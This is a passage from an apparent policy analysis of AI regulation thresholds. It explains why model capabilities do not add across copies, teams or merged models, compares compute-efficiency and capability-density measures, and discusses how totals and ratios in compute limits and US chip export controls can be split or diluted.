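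The condition that adding the same object to both pans doesn't change which is heavier can also fail when models solve different problems. Say model A solves 60 problems, model B solves 50 others, and model C solves the same 60 as A. A is better than B, but A and C together solve 60, while B and C together solve 110.

Real models are often closer to always solving some problems and never solving others than to having the same chance on every problem. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 fairly small models in teams of up to 30 copies, mostly requiring them to answer before explaining. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy solved 34.3 percent on average, and 54.4 percent were solved by at least one of 30 copies. If each attempt at any problem had a 34.3 percent chance of success, the 30 copies together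 would have solved practically all of them.

Problems that a model never solves also violate the condition that enough light objects outweigh a heavy one. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) analysed public data in which the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 programming-contest problems and never solved 87 of them. For any one of those 87, this suggests that the model's chance of success per attempt is below about 0.0003, though not necessarily zero. On other problems, more attempts help. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the eight-billion-parameter version solved 82.9 percent of a set of mathematics problems within 100 attempts and 98.4 percent within 10,000.

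After only a few attempts per problem, a tester usually cannot tell which kind the unsolved problems are. Singh and Singh prove that success counts from n attempts per problem do not, in general, determine the success rate for more than n attempts, however many problems the test includes. In their four examples, results from 16 attempts left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor that ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600.

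The formula also assumes a perfect check, which few tasks have. Suppose a model writes a correct program 10 percent of the time, and the tests accept every correct program but also 5 percent of incorrect ones. Of every 1,000 attempts, the tests accept 100 correct programs and 45 incorrect ones, so only 69 percent of accepted programs are correct. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes but do not improve this percentage. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that with such tests, no number of attempts by a weak model can match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized wrongly accepted answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

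### Voting and merging

When answers can't be checked, copies of a model can vote on them. With enough copies, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. If a question has two possible answers and the copies answer independently, a large group is almost always right when each copy is right 60 percent of the time, and almost always wrong when each is right 40 percent of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that voting captured almost none of the potential gain from extra copies when the models answered directly.

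Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but on average 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

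Statisticians express the effect as a number of independent voters. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of N voters, the group is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, thirty voters are worth 1.9, and no number of voters is worth more than two. Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of a model estimate quantities in physics, geography and demography, averaging reduced the error by only about 6 percent, because most of it came from biases that all the copies shared. A mixed team of five small models did beat each of its members on this task.

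Developers can also join models by averaging their weights. Averaging two identical copies gives the same model again, so here two copies are worth exactly one. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied what happens with unlike models. They fine-tuned a base model into nine specialists, in subjects such as algebra, chemistry and programming, and merged them in different combinations. Repeating this for base models of seven sizes gave them 10,866 merged models. The average loss for k merged specialists followed

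L(k) = floor + A / (k + b)

where b is small. If b is zero, merging five specialists removes 80 percent of the loss above the floor that one specialist has, and merging nine removes 89 percent. The floor depends on the size of the base model, so under this formula adding specialists cannot do everything that a larger base model can.

### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as web search. A team of agents can divide the work and exchange messages, so it might do things that none of its members could do alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

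| Task | Best kind of team, relative to one agent | Worst kind of team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a coordinating agent could have other agents read company filings and news at the same time. The crafting game involved little work that could be divided. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, though only the crafting was necessary, and used much of its budget on messages. More generally, extra agents tended to reduce success on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45 percent of the time. The software results come from only 20 tasks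 for each combination of model and team.

A limit on working steps does not equalise the amount of text each side generates. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) instead gave both sides the same number of "thinking tokens", the text a model writes while working out an answer, on questions that required combining several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39.0 percent and the best team design 38.0. With larger budgets, single agents were also the best or statistically level with the best. With only 100 tokens, the best team design led by 37.0 to 29.0, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models produced hardly any useful reasoning.

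Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason. An agent's message is based on what that agent has read, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than the original material. A single agent that has all the material and uses it perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a team. But real models often miss things in long or cluttered texts, so a team that sorts the material first could do better.

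*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found that teams did better at comparable compute. It tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. One attempt scored 64.3 percent. With up to about 20 times as much compute, voting reached 68.7 percent, debate between copies 70.0, and a "mixture of agents", in which some copies draft answers and others combine them, 71.4. The best team therefore gained only 7.1 points over a single attempt while using many times the compute.

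*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies, including these three. Many published gains come from comparing a team with one attempt by one model. Of 123 teams that beat a single attempt, 53 lost their lead when compared with repeated attempts. In 74 percent of all 474 comparisons with repeated attempts or matched resources, the team was not ahead. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this percentage is weak evidence about teams in general. More usefully, the paper identifies conditions under which communication can help: the agents have different information, an outside check catches errors, or the agents make different mistakes.

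Giving agents different information is not enough if they fail to share it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of a small model each saw part of the evidence for a four-way choice. After debating, they were right 18 percent of the time, worse than guessing. One copy with all the evidence was right 93 percent of the time.

The number of agents can also make little difference. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy on the school mathematics problems rose by 26.5 points with one partner and by 26.6 points with 29. Part of that gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering again, which a single copy could also have had.

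Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025, and stronger agents may coordinate better. But working as a team improved the same models' performance by 81 percent on one task and reduced it by 70 percent on another. A regulator has to test a team to know what it can do, because its members' individual scores do not determine how it performs.

### One large run and ten small ones

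Training is where compute adds most clearly, so it is worth comparing one run of 10^26 operations with ten separate runs of 10^25. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described a model's loss with the formula

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss due to limited size and limited data.

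Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the published constants. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the results worse. They reconstructed 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The original constants implied that compute is best used with about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected constants imply about 20, which DeepMind's other two methods also supported. With that ratio of about 20, the formula gives the following predictions.

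| | One run of 10^26 FLOP | Each of ten runs of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 913 billion | 289 billion |
| Training tokens | 18.3 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Total loss | 1.880 | 1.912 |

The large model's loss is 0.032 lower than that of each of the ten small models, which cuts the loss above E by about a third. The typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.8 to 15.3 percent. An eleventh small run would produce another model with a loss of 1.912. Averaging the small models' predictions would probably lower the loss somewhat, but the user would have to run all of them for every token.

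If the developer instead spends all ten portions of compute on the same small model, its loss falls most of the way to that of the large model. Training the 289-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text also takes 10^26 operations, and the formula gives a loss of 1.886. This assumes that the developer can find 58 trillion tokens of suitable text. The EU and state rules add up compute separately for each model, which matches what happens to the loss.

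The exact figures are uncertain. The runs behind the formula used at most roughly 5 × 10^22 operations, so predictions for 10^26 extrapolate by a factor of about 2,000. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) also notes that researchers choose the starting values for the standard fitting procedure by rule of thumb. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's advice on balancing size and data withstands various changes to the analysis. DeepMind's original constants give a gap of 0.044 between the large and small models rather than 0.032, so the large run comes out ahead with either set. It is harder to predict from the large model's loss how much more it can do.

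### What kind of number a capability score is

A score can be useful even when scores can't be added. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which comparisons make sense. An ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, gives only the order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios are not, because the zero is arbitrary, so water at 60°C is not twice as hot as water at 30°C. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, has a real zero, so ratios are also meaningful.

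The Epoch Capabilities Index, like the Celsius scale, has an arbitrary zero point. The research group Epoch AI calculates the index from 41 benchmarks, and a model scores higher if it does better on harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged.

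Epoch therefore had to choose a zero and a unit. According to a staff comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch set them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. On this scale, GPT-5 scores 15 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, GPT-5 would score 67 percent higher, with no change in either model. Dividing the index by compute gives a number that also depends on this choice.

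METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability in a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long a model can work on its own, because models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

The time horizons of different models cannot be added, even though they are expressed in minutes, which have a real zero and form a ratio scale. The minutes measure how long tasks take humans, so two successive two-hour tasks make four hours of human work, but two models with two-hour horizons do not make a model with a four-hour horizon. Suppose a four-hour task consists of two two-hour halves, and the second half builds on the first. If each model completes its half with a probability of 50 percent, the pair completes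 the task 25 percent of the time. One model doing both halves would succeed equally often if its chances were the same for each half.

The ratio between two time horizons also depends on the success rate. In the formula that METR (2026) published in March, the horizon for a success rate p is

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both separately for each model. Suppose one model has a horizon of two hours and β = 1, and another has four hours and β = 0.5. At 50 percent success the second model's horizon is twice as long. At 80 percent the first has a horizon of 30 minutes and the second only 15. A rule based on time horizons would have to specify the success rate, because even the order of two models can depend on it.

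### Where output does add

All of this concerns how well a group performs on one task. A company with a hundred copies of a model could instead give each copy a separate task, and then their output would add up. If one copy translates 20 documents a day, a hundred copies translate 2,000. Fortuna and Bertalanič call such tasks additive, following the psychologist Ivan Steiner. Output per day passes the two-copies test, so it is as extensive as hardware speed.

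Some research works this way too. Suppose each experiment has a one percent chance of producing a useful result. If each copy runs one experiment, a hundred copies produce one useful result on average, and a thousand produce ten. The expected number of results adds across copies, although the probability of getting at least one does not, since it is 63 percent for a hundred copies and cannot exceed 100 percent. For a company or government that wants many discoveries and does not mind which copy makes them, the expected number may be the better measure of what the copies can do.

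Even expected output does not add up if the copies find the same things. Suppose a program has 100 faults and each copy of a model has an independent 30 percent chance of finding each one. One copy finds 30 faults on average, and two find 51 different faults rather than 60. If some faults are easy for every copy and others nearly impossible, the second copy adds even less. Coordination also takes time and effort. The French engineer Max Ringelmann found that people working together on additive tasks each contributed less as the group grew. AI agents do not get lazy as people do, but they may spend time on messages and on repeating one another's work.

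Many research projects also have steps that depend on earlier ones. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish the project more than ten times as fast as one copy. And if a project needs an idea that the model has practically no chance of finding, a thousand copies may run a thousand times as many experiments and still not finish the project.

When the output of copies does add up, it grows with the compute used to run them. A company that runs a model on ten times as many chips gets up to ten times the output, with no change in training compute. For harms that grow with the number of copies, a limit on the speed of a cluster is therefore more suitable than a limit on training compute.

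## Capability per unit of compute, and whether it is independent of size

Researchers calculate capability per unit of compute in several ways, which can rank the same models in opposite orders. The simplest is to divide a model's score by the number of operations used to train it. Others estimate how much compute or how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same score.

### Dividing a score by compute

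The research firm AIMultiple publishes a simple index that divides models' scores on ten benchmarks by the resources the models consume, including training compute. It reports that the index rose roughly fifteenfold between 2023 and 2026. Much of that rise depends on the choice of benchmarks. For its comparison of 2024 and 2025, AIMultiple switched to a harder set, and the index rose by 362 percent. Its averages for the easier set rose by only 48 percent.

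If a capability score has an arbitrary zero, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, moving the zero can reverse a ranking of models by score per unit of compute. Suppose one model scores 100 and used 2 units of compute, while another scores 160 and used 3. The first has 50 points per unit and the second 53.3, so the second looks more efficient. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing about the models, but the first then has 100 points per unit and the second 86.7. Adding a constant always raises the ratio more for the model that used less compute, and if the constant is large enough, the models are ranked from least compute to most.

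A test score with a real zero, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, avoids this problem. But the score per unit of compute still falls steeply as models get larger. For example, suppose a developer trains five models by the same method, and the score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Points per 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
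| 10^22 | 110 | 110 |
| 10^23 | 120 | 12 |
| 10^24 | 130 | 1.3 |
| 10^25 | 140 | 0.14 |
| 10^26 | 150 | 0.015 |

The weakest model has more than 7,000 times as much capability per unit of compute as the strongest. A rule for models above a certain ratio would therefore cover the weakest model first and the strongest last, while a rule for models below a certain ratio would do little more than duplicate a threshold on total compute.

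Real models' scores differ too little to have much effect on the ratio of capability to compute. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.06 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 158.55, or 8 percent more. The European Commission accepts errors of 30 percent in a developer's compute estimate, so an accepted error could change the ratio more than nearly a year of progress in capability did.

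If the system is a training run, capability per unit of compute also fails the two-copies test, so it isn't intensive. Two identical runs take twice the compute of one, but the pair of models has roughly the capability of one because capability isn't extensive. The quotient therefore halves, as temperature divided by mass does when two identical objects are combined.

The score in the table rises with the logarithm of compute, but dividing by that logarithm instead of by compute gives a ranking that depends on the unit of compute. With compute in FLOP, the smallest model gets 110 / 22 = 5.0 and the largest gets 150 / 26 = 5.8. In units of 10^20 FLOP, the logarithms are 2 and 6, so the smallest gets 55 and the largest gets 25. The number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute is 10 throughout the table, and it doesn't depend on the unit of compute or on where the score's zero is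 set. But it describes the whole series of models, so a regulator cannot use it to decide which of the five to cover.

### The efficiency multiplier

A better approach is to divide compute by compute. Choose a reference method, and write C_ref(S) for the compute it needs to reach a score S. If a developer reached S with compute C, then

efficiency multiplier M = C_ref(S) / C

effective compute = M · C

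The five models in the table serve as the reference. Another developer with a better method might, for example, reach a score of 140 with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The reference method needs 10^25 FLOP for the same score, so the multiplier is 5. If the developer then uses 10^26 FLOP and the multiplier stays the same, the effective compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reference method would score about 157 with that much compute, so the developer's new model should too.

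Adding 100 to every score leaves the multiplier unchanged, because the method uses scores only to find the matching reference model. It requires only a test that can establish when two models are equally good, not an additive scale or a true zero.

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A threshold based on total compute would treat the two models alike, even though gpt-oss-20b has far higher capability per unit of compute.

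For a finished model, effective compute is just the model's score in different units. Multiplying M by C cancels the actual compute and leaves C_ref(S), the compute the reference method would need to reach the same score. Anyone who has already tested the model could use the score directly. The multiplier is more useful before a large training run, when the developer can measure it on small models and use it to predict how good the large one will be.

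Like total compute, the multiplier also depends on whose compute is counted. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. If the teacher is the reference and 97 percent counts as a match, the multiplier is about 33. If the developer must also count the teacher's training compute, the total is 103 percent of the teacher's, and the multiplier drops to just under one.

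Two identical training runs together have the same multiplier as one, because the reference method would also need two runs to produce the same two models. The multiplier is intensive, or independent of size, in that limited sense. But a developer who wants to predict the result of a large run needs the multiplier to stay the same when a single run gets ten times larger, as the density of brass does when a block gets larger. Whether it does is an empirical question.

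### How the multiplier changes with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran such experiments, allowing the multiplier to vary with compute. They mainly compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. They trained small models of both kinds, with at most 29 million parameters, on the same web text.

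The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to bring the loss down to 3.4 above its floor, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5 above. The Transformers' advantage therefore grew as the models improved.

The reason is that the two designs have different scaling exponents. For each of them, the loss above the floor follows

L − E = A / C^α

where α is about 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives a multiplier proportional to

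C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the compute spent on the Transformer. Each tenfold increase in C raises the multiplier by a factor of about 2.4, and effective compute by a factor of 24. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the multiplier would be the same at every scale.

For many other improvements, the exponents are nearly equal. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by undoing several changes developers made after 2017, such as changes to how the model represents word order. Its exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version. By the same formula, the multiplier between them would rise by only about 11 percent per tenfold increase in compute, and they treat it as constant. The multiplier is therefore nearly independent of size for some improvements but depends heavily on size for others.

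Changes that depend on scale may account for most of the historical gains. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute of a notable model in 2023, and obtained a total multiplier of 3,360 over the LSTM. Two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and balancing parameters and training data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended contributed a factor of 3.7. All the changes that do not depend on scale contributed a combined factor of 2.6.

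Earlier work usually treated efficiency as one number that rises over time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the Transformer's contribution at a factor of about seven, or a fifth of all progress over nine years on a logarithmic scale. They added that this might be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively, and the later experiments suggest it did.

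The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. If the true difference between the exponents is up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also had little published work on tuning large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and that an effect of scale may itself change with scale. But the measured rise from 7.9 to 29 does not rely on extrapolation, and it shows that a multiplier can depend on the size of the run.

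The multiplier also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. One developer might therefore report a multiplier of 2 and another a multiplier of 3,000 for the same model.

A regulator also cannot work out a multiplier from the published gain for each technique a developer used. When Gundlach and colleagues tested individual changes separately and multiplied the gains, they got 21.7, but a model with all the changes together had a multiplier of 7.9.

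### Capability density

Capability density compares models by size instead of training compute. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define it as

density = N_ref(S) / N

where N is the number of parameters in the model and N_ref(S) is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 performs like a reference model with 12 billion.

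To find N_ref, the researchers trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters on different amounts of text. They fitted a curve relating model size and amount of training data to the loss on the answers to benchmark questions. These models were too weak to score well on the benchmarks, so the researchers used stronger models to fit a second curve, from loss to score. For any given model, they then used the curves to convert its score to a loss and that loss to a reference model size, assuming that the reference model had trained on one trillion tokens.

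They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they named the "densing law". A later version of the study covered 51 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3.

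A legal threshold on density would cover some small models before more capable large ones. When Xiao and colleagues wrote, Llama 3.1 405B was one of the best open models, but small models such as MiniCPM-3-4B had a higher density.

Density is also a poor guide to training efficiency because it doesn't account for how long the developer trained the model, and longer training raises both density and compute. Meta trained the first Llama models on at most 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data.

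Under the corrected loss formula for DeepMind's models, density and the efficiency multiplier can diverge widely, because a model can use its parameters well but its training compute poorly. Training a model with 289 billion parameters on 58 trillion tokens takes 10^26 FLOP. A reference model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 700 billion parameters to match it, so the smaller model has a density of 2.4. But the reference model would need only 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the smaller model's efficiency multiplier is about 0.6.

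According to Tsinghua University, density rests on the hypothesis that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if developers make them in the same way. If so, a model's density would be independent of its size, as the density of brass is. This is unlikely, because the reference models are assumed to be trained on one trillion tokens. Under the formula for DeepMind's models, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens has a density of 1, because it is itself a reference model. A model trained with the same 20 tokens per parameter but with 10^25 FLOP has 289 billion parameters. A reference model limited to one trillion tokens would need tens of trillions of parameters to match it, so its density is above 100. At 10^26 FLOP the density is undefined, because no model of any size trained on one trillion tokens can reach the same loss. Xiao and colleagues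 fitted different constants, so their densities would differ, but their reference models have the same kind of limit.

Density also depends on the test. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models about 1,400 facts, many of them obscure, such as the year a particular university was founded. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, which takes parameters. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts 0.0129. Developers have learned to fit more skill in mathematics or programming into each parameter, but apparently not more facts.

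Benjamin and Lawrence repeated Li's analysis and found serious faults in it, including ambiguous or wrong answers to about 9 percent of the questions, but the lack of improvement over time held up in every check they made. They think this refutes the densing law only for factual recall, though they also call the original densing law paper "very suspect" without giving reasons. The distinction between factual recall and other capabilities could matter to a regulator concerned about biological weapons, since a model might become much better at planning experiments without knowing more about pathogens.

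A regulator would also have to know the number of parameters, which leading developers often keep secret. Li originally estimated 9.7 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from its knowledge of facts. Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion after correcting the faults they had found, and they trust neither number. Using one instead of the other would change the model's density by a factor of more than six. For a mixture-of-experts model, the regulator must also choose whether to count all parameters or only those active for each token. If 50 billion of a trillion parameters are active, the choice changes the density twentyfold.

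### Capability per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures capability per watt by dividing the share of questions a model answers acceptably by the average power the chip draws while running it. For the best model and chip for local use, such as on a laptop or workstation, this ratio rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. The share of acceptable answers rose from 23.2 to 71.3 percent, a factor of 3.1, and power fell by a factor of 1.7.

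Accuracy per joule, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report, rose 18-fold because newer chips both finish sooner and draw less power. This measure is independent of size. If a second copy of the model on a second chip answers a second batch of questions, the pair gives twice as many correct answers for twice the energy. Accuracy per watt is independent of size only if one counts the power spent on a single question, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues do. Dividing the pair's accuracy by the power of both chips would halve accuracy per watt.

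Both figures depend on the chip as well as the model. The same models had 1.4 times the accuracy per watt on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, as on an Apple M4 Max. A model could therefore cross a threshold on either figure simply because a customer bought new hardware. The figures are more useful for estimating what people can run at home, beyond a cloud provider's checks.

### Predicting the capability of a planned model

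The efficiency multiplier is the most useful of these ratios to a regulator, but only when combined with total compute. Suppose three developers use the reference scale from the first table, on which 10^26 FLOP gives a score of 150.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier | Effective compute (FLOP) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University model | 10^21 | 20 | 2 × 10^22 | 113 |
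| Large model, standard method | 2 × 10^26 | 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 153 |
| Large model, better method | 5 × 10^25 | 10 | 5 × 10^26 | 157 |

A threshold of 10 on the multiplier would cover the university's model, which is by far the weakest, and miss the second model. A threshold of 10^26 on training compute would cover only the second model and miss the third, which is better. A threshold of 10^26 on effective compute would cover both strong models but not the weak one. A high multiplier means that a developer works efficiently, which is possible even with a small, harmless model.

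Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective compute improves a model's exam results by about one standard deviation among human test-takers. That is roughly the difference between an average candidate and one who beats 84 percent of the others. Redwood gives the estimate wide error bars, and it rests mainly on a few OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose compute had to be guessed.

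The prediction is less reliable when the multiplier depends on scale. Suppose a developer measures a multiplier of 5 on models trained with 10^22 FLOP and plans a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the exponents were equal, effective compute would be 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It would be about 1.5 times that if the exponents differed as much as those of the modern and retro Transformers, and about 36 times that, or 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, if they differed as much as those of the Transformer and the LSTM. A regulator should ask for measurements at several scales, because a single small test could understate the gain from an important new method.

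Everyone would also have to use the same reference method and the same test. Keeping an old reference method makes figures from different years comparable, but someone has to know how well it would perform at today's scale. To measure that directly at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a regulator would have to train a model with the old method, which would cost about $350 million at the price Heim and Koessler assumed for 2024. In practice, the regulator would extrapolate from smaller runs, with the uncertainty that Gundlach and colleagues found.

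Loss is the easiest test to use for this purpose, because it changes smoothly and developers already track it, but it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A multiplier based on loss would show almost no difference between them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models such as o3 was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run. A multiplier based on benchmark scores would include this gain but would also depend on how long each model is allowed to reason.

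Most of the necessary figures are private. Published estimates of how much efficiency improves each year range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300, including error bars, and Epoch AI attributes this range to the shortage of good public data, including on training compute. Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy. When OpenAI published the loss of its models in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this would show competitors where the company stood (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic released its own curve in December, and its chief science officer writes that laboratories rarely share such data (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

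Even the published curves do not give a regulator enough information to calculate a multiplier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase. Other developers cannot test their models on that text unless OpenAI shares it, and loss figures from different texts are not comparable. The regulator would also need to know how much compute was used to train each model. Outsiders can check that figure, as Heim and Koessler note, but to check a multiplier they would need access to the developer's training methods and the results of its smaller experiments, which are among its most valuable secrets.

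## How totals are split and ratios diluted

A company can get under a limit on a total by splitting up what the regulator measures. Splitting does not help with a limit on a ratio, because each part has the same ratio as the whole. The company can instead dilute the ratio by enlarging its denominator, which does not reduce the total and usually increases it.

A cap on capability per unit of compute would encourage developers to dilute the ratio by using more compute. On the reference scale used earlier, a model trained with 10^25 operations scores 140, or 14 points per 10^24 operations. If the law allowed at most 10 points per 10^24 operations, the developer could run another 4 × 10^24 useless operations and comply without changing the model. That would cost about $3 million at the price Heim and Koessler assumed for 2024. For about the same cost, the developer could instead comply by training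 the model further, which would make it slightly more capable. Scores rise slowly with compute, so another 4.2 × 10^24 useful operations would bring the ratio below 10 and raise the score to about 141.5.

Splitting is worthwhile only if the pieces are still useful together. This partly protects limits on training compute, because ten small models do not add up to one large one. Distillation and model expansion can recover some of the lost capability, however. Limits on chips and uranium lack this protection, because a buyer can connect small chips with cables and a state can combine two batches of uranium in one container.

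### Performance density in chip export controls

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but was not covered because it exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

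A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these limits with new ones based on two quantities:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, which makes different number formats roughly comparable. Performance density divides TPP by chip area, counting only logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors. Combining identical chips adds up their TPP but leaves their performance density unchanged.

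| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Exporters needed a licence for data-centre chips in the upper tier. They could ship lower-tier chips to China after notifying the bureau and waiting up to 25 days for any objection.

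The bureau added the density limit to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the limit to cover the A800 too. But the A800 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and that alone puts it in the upper tier now that the data-exchange condition is gone. The density limit matters for chips with a TPP below 4,800.

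The A100 has the same TPP and an area of 826 square millimetres. Cutting it into smaller chips would lower the TPP of each chip but not the performance density.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Result under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper tier |
| Half an A100 | 2,496 | 413 | 6.0 | Upper tier, because of its density |
| Quarter of an A100 | 1,248 | 207 | 6.0 | Not covered |
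| Half an A100's speed on the full area | 2,496 | 826 | 3.0 | Lower tier |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Not covered |

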